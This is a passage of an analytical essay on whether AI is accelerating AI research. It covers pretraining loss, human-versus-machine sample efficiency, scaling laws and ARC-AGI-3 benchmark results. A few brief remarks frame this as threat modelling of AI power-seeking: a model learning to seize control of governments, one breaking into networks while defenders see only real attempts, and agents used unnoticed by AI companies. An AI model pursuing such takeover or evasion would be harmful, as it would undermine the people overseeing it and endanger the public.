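METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has looked for signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading of that figure, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

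These figures are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result still surprised many people who had thought about the question. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

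A pseudonymous blogger offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI systems doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic adopted the same technique later. METR's staff saw internal evidence that outsiders can't, so their view deserves some weight, but the public data fit either explanation.

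If METR is right, slow learners are already speeding up AI research, as Forethought's account requires. The account also requires the speed-up to keep growing. If speed doubled only once, steps that used to take 12 months would take six, and later steps would also take six. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress as roughly steady before and after the jump, although the data are sparse. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but this is a forecast.

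The published figures don't establish that sample efficiency has improved. They are based on test scores, which a company can raise by buying more practice tasks, training for longer or finding a better learning method. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which of these the company did.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a measure that is closer to learning itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss, which is how badly its models predict text before any later training. The loss is given as log-perplexity, the same kind of penalty as in the coin experiment, averaged over a piece of text. Huxiu gives the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that has produced groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual,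 the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, compared with about one year at the new rate.

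AI may have contributed to this. According to Huxiu, OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, helped with the insights behind its recent pretraining. OpenAI also says its agents can now complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Pachocki thinks many advances in deep learning could come in quick succession around 2027.

But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The gains from two years of human research would have arrived at once, on hardware that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which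 gives this explanation some support. A company that has made so little progress for so long can improve quickly for a while without help from AI. Mowshowitz also mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it.

Progress on other measures of ability didn't speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note about this mismatch. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better may not score correspondingly better on tests.

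The loss record doesn't show a gain in sample efficiency either, because it plots loss against the date. Suppose one model reaches a loss of 0.80 after reading 40 trillion tokens and a later model reaches it after 10 trillion of the same kind. The later model is four times as sample-efficient. But if we know only that the later model has a lower loss, the cause could be a better learning method, a larger model or more training data. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it can't show how quickly a finished model adapts to something new.

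Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the causes of progress by training small models with different combinations of publicly available training data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

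Patel and Han's result doesn't measure sample efficiency directly, and small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen data. They also think the new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. But their result suggests that AI research could speed up considerably before anyone finds a better way for models to learn. Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data by training models on different versions and comparing the scores. They could do this with published methods, avoiding the paradigm tax.

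## Measurements of the gap between human and machine learning

In Forethought's account, AI research eventually produces a learner that needs no more examples than a person does. When that happens depends partly on how large the gap between human and machine learning is today. Estimates of the gap range from a factor of a few hundred to a factor of several million, mostly because people disagree about what to count.

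In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel guesses that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 210 million words, and he gives 200 million. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a million-fold. Published figures suggest a smaller gap. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists four open models trained on 14.8 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, or 74,000 to 200,000 times a person's 200 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a still smaller gap. Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, and the paper says large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much and still do worse than people on many tests.

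Using the published description of AlphaStar's training, Knoche calculated that the system played roughly 13,300 years of StarCraft II against itself, less than a quarter of Bouchard's 60,000 years. Twelve groups of processors each generated about 25,000 new steps of play a second for 44 days, and each step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time. AlphaStar also trained on about 18 years of recorded human games.

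The table compares these figures with human ones. The calculations are based on cars averaging 30 miles an hour and a keen chess player playing ten games a day for 30 years. The 23 years of StarCraft is Bouchard's deliberately generous estimate for a professional.

| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million words | 14.8 to 40 trillion tokens | 74,000 to 200,000 |
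| Driving, counting only lessons | 20 hours | 10 billion miles (Tesla), about 330 million hours | 17 million |
| Driving, counting all waking life to age 16 | 93,000 hours | The same | 3,600 |
| StarCraft II | 23 years | 13,300 years (AlphaStar) | 580 |
| Chess | 110,000 games | 40 million games (AlphaZero) | 365 |

The driving ratio falls nearly 5,000-fold if the learner's childhood counts as training. The amount of machine training is also uncertain. Tesla's customers supervised the system over those 10 billion miles, and the company probably didn't train on all of that driving. Waymo's cars have driven only about 200 million miles on public roads, which is about 70 times as many hours as a teenager has been awake, but Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles.

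The chess ratio may be unfair for another reason. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on natural and artificial intelligence, suggests comparing AlphaZero's games with all the games professionals have played. This makes some sense, because a modern player learns openings from books that sum up thousands of other people's games, while AlphaZero had to learn them from its own games.

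Robots may be Patel's best example, because the person and the AI control the same hardware. He says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but AI still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with one after training on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

### What counts as a person's data

One objection to these ratios is that evolution has already done most of a person's training. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained network. Its roughly 3 billion letters, each one of four, would fit in about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights, his rough figure for a leading one, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per weight, which is nearly 7,000 times as much. Patel thinks evolution supplied good settings for learning and good signals of success, and that the brain does the equivalent of pretraining during life.

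The size of the genome limits how much evolution could pass on, but not how much trial and error went into finding it. Knoche notes that drives such as curiosity and pain took hundreds of millions of years of selection, and that AI developers would need some substitute for that search. But once someone had found a learning method that fits in a genome, it would be easy to copy, which is close to what Byrnes fears.

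Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data to learn each further skill. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, while an experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A model may also attempt a practice problem hundreds or thousands of times where a student would try it once or twice. Knoche replies that models don't always need this much training, since they can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once.

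Another objection is that children learn from far more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much a four-year-old has seen:

$$2 \text{ million nerve fibres} \times 10 \text{ bytes per second} \times 16{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 1{,}150 \text{ terabytes}$$

The text for a large language model came to about 20 terabytes, so the child had received 57 times as much data. Knoche thinks this ratio is too high, because measurements on guinea-pig eyes suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes, and a person's two eyes see much the same thing. After correcting for both and using a larger, more recent collection of text, he estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model gets from text.

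That still depends on treating the eye's whole signal as worth learning from. Knoche's rate is about 12 million bits a second. He counts a token of text as 4 bits, so the eyes would supply the equivalent of 3 million tokens a second. Patel also allows for the senses, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A total of 100 billion works out at about 260 tokens a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Knoche's rate. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls the raw rate meaningless because most of what people see is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. This seems right, although nobody knows how much useful information remains without the repetition. If it is 100 billion tokens, the gap with current models is 150 to 400 times, compared with 74,000 to 200,000 times for words alone.

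Patel and Byrnes both reply that blind and deafblind people are as intelligent as anyone else, except on tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain comes from sight. If so, a person blind from birth receives less information than a language model gets from text, even by Knoche's count. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

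The case of blind people is a strong argument against the idea that people are clever because they see so much. But none of these writers cites a study of it, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their fluid intelligence is often normal. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body together supply about as much information as sight. If he is right, blind people still have plenty to learn from.

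Children can also choose what to learn, by asking questions or trying things out, and in theory this could account for the whole gap. The same essay argues that it probably doesn't, because children choose badly. They watch one video hundreds of times, and the essay's author, as a child, spent weeks running Mario into the first pit of a video game to hear the sound he made.

### What size alone could do

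The brain is also much bigger than any current model. Knoche counts about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, compared with a rumoured 10 trillion weights for one of the largest models. Equating a synapse with a weight is very rough. Larger models generally need less data to reach the same loss, but this comparison doesn't show how much less.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and fitted a formula to the results. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model they then built to test their conclusions:

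$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. The constants *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* come from the fit.

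The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A compute-optimal model is one that reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. At that point, making the model 1% bigger and the data 1% smaller must leave the loss unchanged. The first change lowers the size penalty by *a*% of itself, and the second raises the data penalty by *b*% of itself, so

$$a \cdot \frac{A}{N^a} = b \cdot \frac{B}{D^b}$$

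The size penalty is therefore *b*/*a* times the data penalty, and the two together are (1 + *b*/*a*) times the data penalty.

Now give the model unlimited weights. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow to fill the space it leaves without changing the loss. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that this allows,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

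With the published values of *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the model needs about 8.5 times less data. Patel, who makes the same argument, rounds this to 10.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fit was faulty because the software had stopped before reaching the best values. They reconstructed most of the data from a published graph, and their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, reduce the data saving for a model with unlimited weights to a factor of about 7.1. A brain-sized model would save less. Under the corrected fit, a model 15 times bigger than the compute-optimal one reaches the same loss with 3.9 times less data.

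These savings apply only to compute-optimal models, and companies often train smaller models on far more data because a small model is cheaper to run. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a loss of 1.97 under the corrected formula. A model with 10 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens would have a slightly worse loss of 2.01, despite using 14 times as much data. A model with unlimited weights could match this smaller model using about 180 times less data. So part of the gap in training tokens comes from companies choosing to save money on running their models.

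Even with unlimited weights, most of the gap would remain. According to the formula, a model would still need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla and about 110 billion to match the smaller model. Both figures are several hundred times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood.

### How far the law can be trusted

The calculation extends the law well beyond the evidence for it. Hoffmann and colleagues used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, so a person's 200 million words are one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount they tested. The formula is also least accurate for very large models trained on very little data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than other runs that used a similar amount of computation. By comparison, a person has about one word for every 750,000 synapses.

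Later work suggests that the penalties for size and data aren't simply additive. In *Skaling*, a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla law was accurate for balanced models but inaccurate when size and data were badly out of proportion. They got a better fit by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power. The formula for the saving stays the same, since both penalties are still inside the sum, but *a* and *b* change. Their values of *a* and *b* for two sets of training runs give savings of about 7.7 and 2.7.

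Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied models trained repeatedly on a small collection of text. They found that a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones, which suggests that the additive law overestimates how well size can substitute for data.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such formulas. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's advice on dividing computation between model size and data held up well. That result is reassuring for companies planning a training run, but it is weak evidence about a model with unlimited weights.

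More basically, loss is a strange standard for comparing machines with people. Knoche says that even language models from 2022 predicted the next word better than people do. A person becomes a competent adult without reaching Chinchilla's loss, so an artificial learner as capable as a person might not need to reach it either. The law also describes only one family of networks trained in one way. It supports Patel's claim that making those networks bigger won't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out that a different learning method could.

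### People without their usual advantages

Knoche thinks unfair comparisons account for most of the gap, and that familiar methods could close most of the rest. His evidence for the first claim includes an experiment by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a game in which the player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They changed the graphics to hide what the objects were but left the game itself the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

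| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects also hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of the visual cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay. People evidently learn games quickly in large part because they already know what ladders, keys and spikes are for.

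People still learned much faster than the machine when the visual cues were hidden. Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, because the full game was too large for the learning programs of the time. People needed about 3,000 actions with normal graphics and 6,500 with the cues hidden, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Even in the full game with all of the visual cues hidden, people could still use some of what they knew, such as that objects fall and that the left arrow moves the character left.

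### Machines that get more from experience

Reinforcement learning has become much more efficient since then. Knoche describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that learns to predict how a game will respond to its actions and uses the predictions to plan. As it improves, it also goes back over old experience to learn more from it. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark.

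The average hides a wide spread. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 games and lost on 11, sometimes by a huge margin.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program did well mostly in games that call for quick reactions and give points often, but badly in those where a player has to explore a maze or carry out a long series of actions before scoring. Knoche attributes this to people starting with a good idea of what is worth trying, which the program has to discover. That fits what happened when Dubey and colleagues took such ideas away. The pattern also means that the program is weakest at the kind of step a plan to take power would depend on, where feedback comes late and there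 are few clues.

Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. It never played the real game in training. It learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside the simulation. According to Knoche, it did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. It could also learn most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses. Even so, most people would need to watch far less than 2,500 hours of play to find a diamond.

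### Language models on a small diet

Researchers have also tried to get more out of limited text, most simply by training on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, the same number Patel gives for a person. With ordinary methods, too many passes over the text or too many weights made the models worse, because they memorised the text. The researchers prevented this with a penalty on large weights up to 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with enough computation, these changes together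 would match the ordinary method's performance while using 5.17 times less data.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with only 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a model during training, trained each to learn from the one before, and combined their predictions. After 960 passes in total, the combined predictions were as good as a reference method would produce with about 12.9 times as much text. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the reference method would need an average of 16 times as much text to match them. These are impressive gains for one year, but reducing a 100,000-fold gap by a factor of 12.9 still leaves a gap of nearly 8,000-fold. The savings from model size and from better training probably also overlap, because the model was already very large for so little text, with 18 weights per token.

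Other methods create extra training material. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Knoche describes, a model learns to write one document from another on a related subject, then writes new documents for training. With models of up to 6 billion weights, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much real text. In another experiment from 2026, researchers trained a model on simple moving patterns before training it on language. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, presumably because working out the rule behind a pattern is good practice for reading.

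The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child receives. The smallest track in 2026 allowed 10 million words of training text, which a model could reread until it had read 100 million words in total. The leading entries in September chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored 36% to 41%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. At this scale, the models had learned some grammar and almost no physical common sense, although a child who had heard as few words would also have spent years handling objects.

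Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their AI system, Qiushi Engine, did the research behind the top entry by itself, including reading the literature, designing the methods and running the experiments. This is a small example of what Forethought expects, a system that needs a lot of data working on how to learn from less. The entry scored 42.25 overall, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. The improvement is real but tiny, and it is little evidence of whether such a system could find a fundamentally better method.

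### Whether imagined experience counts

Most of these gains in sample efficiency use a lot of extra computation. Knoche concludes that closing the gap will generally take more computing power than leading systems use now, so he sees no reason to expect anyone to train human-level AI on a gaming chip. He also rejects Bouchard's view that AI is missing something fundamental. He thinks the main missing pieces, such as learned simulations and lasting memory, are already known, but nobody has yet combined them at large scale.

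Byrnes replied that he agrees the teenager's earlier life counts, and that he had never based his argument on comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a car company's whole data set. He argues that no system trained with existing methods could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If a method could achieve this, he thinks somebody would have used it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

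Knoche gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some known improvements and trained on about two years of varied driving, could drive as well as a person. Two years of continuous driving is nearly 600 times as long as 30 hours, so even if he is right, the system would not meet Byrnes's challenge. Knoche also pointed out that it would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. This memory requirement might explain why no company has built such a system, but it doesn't show that the method would work.

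They disagree most sharply about replayed and imagined experience. Byrnes regards all 40 million of AlphaZero's games as essential to understanding how it learns, even if it could have simulated nearly all of them internally. A person who replays a memory or imagines a chess game is mostly not paying attention to anything else, so this practice takes time away from new experience. Both have to fit within one lifetime, which is too short to imagine 40 million games. On this view, EfficientZero's two hours and the 100 million tokens used by Mandal and colleagues are misleading figures. Mandal and colleagues made 960 passes over their data, for a total of 96 billion tokens, or 480 times a person's lifetime of words.

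One participant suggested that people might run simulations unconsciously, much faster than real life. Byrnes didn't find this plausible. If it were true, human learning would look much more like EfficientZero's.

Byrnes seems right to count all practice when comparing a brain with an algorithm. But Knoche's count of real attempts is more useful for judging a system that has to break into a network, because the defenders can notice only those attempts. The total amount of practice matters more for judging who can afford to build such a system.

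Byrnes also said that he expects powerful AI to run on so little hardware more because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does than because of sample efficiency. So Knoche could be right about the data without refuting Byrnes.

### Reading danger from the gap

A 100,000-fold gap between a model and a person measures training a company has already paid for, not what the finished model can do or how quickly it adapts. Knoche thinks companies could automate work quickly even if AI stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people forever.

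The ratio is more informative about skills that no model has yet. Suppose a person can learn a job such as accounting in 2,000 hours and a machine needs 1,000 times as much experience, or 2 million hours. A company could collect that in a year by recording a thousand accountants at work, but nobody could collect 2 million hours of recordings of people seizing control of governments. If the machine needed only ten times as much experience as a person, a determined developer might be able to teach it that skill with history books, simulations and a few experienced advisers.

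The danger also depends on why the gap exists. Byrnes believes people learn quickly because they have a better algorithm. If so, discovering it could bring a very large and sudden improvement. Knoche believes people learn quickly because of everything they already know. That would make a sudden leap less likely, but a model trained on most of what people have written may already share much of that advantage, so a person's lead over it on an unfamiliar task could be far smaller than the training figures suggest.

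## Tests of adaptation to unfamiliar tasks

One way to measure that lead is to give people and AI systems a task that is new to both and count how much experience each needs. ARC-AGI-3 does this with 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 as the third in a series of tests based on his definition of intelligence. At the time, every leading model scored below 1%. By November, models from three companies scored above 97% in their most favourable set-ups.

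### The earlier puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format, but its rules have more steps and people take about five minutes.

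Simply making language models bigger did little to raise their scores on these puzzles. Scores rose once models began to reason at length before answering, but this was expensive at first. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle in late 2024, and GPT-5.2 cost about $12 a year later, though much of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel. On ARC-AGI-2, the winner of the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. That December the start-up Poetiq used GPT-5.2 to reach 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, as The Decoder reported in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* as of 20 November 2026 are 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

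Part of this progress probably came from practice. Such puzzles are easy to generate and check, so a company can have a model write millions of them, solve them and train on the solutions. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or say which number stood for which colour. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour scheme. The foundation concluded that the model had been trained on plenty of ARC data. If so, the puzzles were less unfamiliar to the model than they were meant to be.

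### How the games work

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

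The designers tried to rely only on things nearly everyone knows, for example that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that a player pressing keys at random would win a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

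Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The foundation uses half of them to test companies' models and keeps the other half for its competition.

To set a human standard, the foundation paid members of the public at least $115 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for every game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

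The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody in a small group could solve each one. Most people would score well below 100%. The results for individual games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished every level in 145 of those attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

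### A worked score

The score depends on the number of actions a system takes in the game. Reasoning and running code don't count, so the test measures a kind of sample efficiency and ignores compute efficiency. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The level score is then

$$S = \left(\frac{\text{median person's actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2$$

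A system that beats the median can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which can make up for a poor result elsewhere, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Here is an invented example:

| Level | Weight | Median person's actions | System's actions | Level score | Points added |
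|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 160 | 6.25% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The system gets about 17% for the game, although it finished four of the five levels. Its total score is the average over all the games. A system would get a total of roughly 0.5% if it finished the first level in four of the 55 games as quickly as a typical person and finished no other levels.

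### From below 1% to 100%

The table gives scores on the private games. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The last column gives the best published score, if any, with software suited to that model.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
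| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026) gives the standard scores for November in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's results for the year. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also has a published score of 99.1%.

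OpenAI drew attention to the software around the model, usually called a harness, in July. 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), explains that the foundation's harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. (Both scores are for the easier public games, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

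ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results under two setups. With only its own notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. With a harness that kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000, and 96.7% with extended reasoning switched off. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the 37-point difference between the first two scores came from retaining more of its own work.

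Astra still took useful notes, in a shorthand it invented to record details such as which cell to click to rotate a part, or the order in which to lengthen and shorten several moving parts. All the published runs used notes, so it is unknown how much of the 62.7% depends on them.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

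This doesn't quite show that Astra learns from less experience than a person, because the count combines exploring a level with finishing it. Suppose a person takes 30 actions to discover the rules and 30 more to reach the goal. A system might take 35 to discover the rules but only 15 to reach the goal, because it plans the shortest route. It would score better despite learning more slowly. The people were also paid for finishing games, with no bonus for using fewer actions. Even so, a system that needed hundreds of times as much experience as a person could not get close to these scores.

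Developers outside the largest companies can also get strong results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a freely available Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Running for nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access or any training on the test games, it scored 75.56 out of 100 on the competition's public leaderboard. Anyone with the skill to build such an agent could use it on other unfamiliar software, and no AI company would be able to notice.

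Many other models still do badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, but only 2.6% on the games. Evidently, a system can be good at working out a rule from examples and still do badly when it has to find the examples itself.

### How models failed in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 replays. AI coding tools compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

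The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not how it helped complete the task. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint, but it never worked out that it had to use the two together to copy the picture.

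The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted moves testing that idea. The coin network trained on a narrow range of biases would make a similar mistake with a two-headed coin. Unlike that network, a language model might correct itself if it tracks which predictions failed.

Sometimes a model completed a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The next level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but failed to act on it.

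At least some of these failures may have been due to forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that no leading model had got past the first level of the bucket game on the official leaderboard, but that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A system that seems unable to learn may only be unable to remember what it has worked out, which is much easier to fix.

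### Whether the games are a fair test

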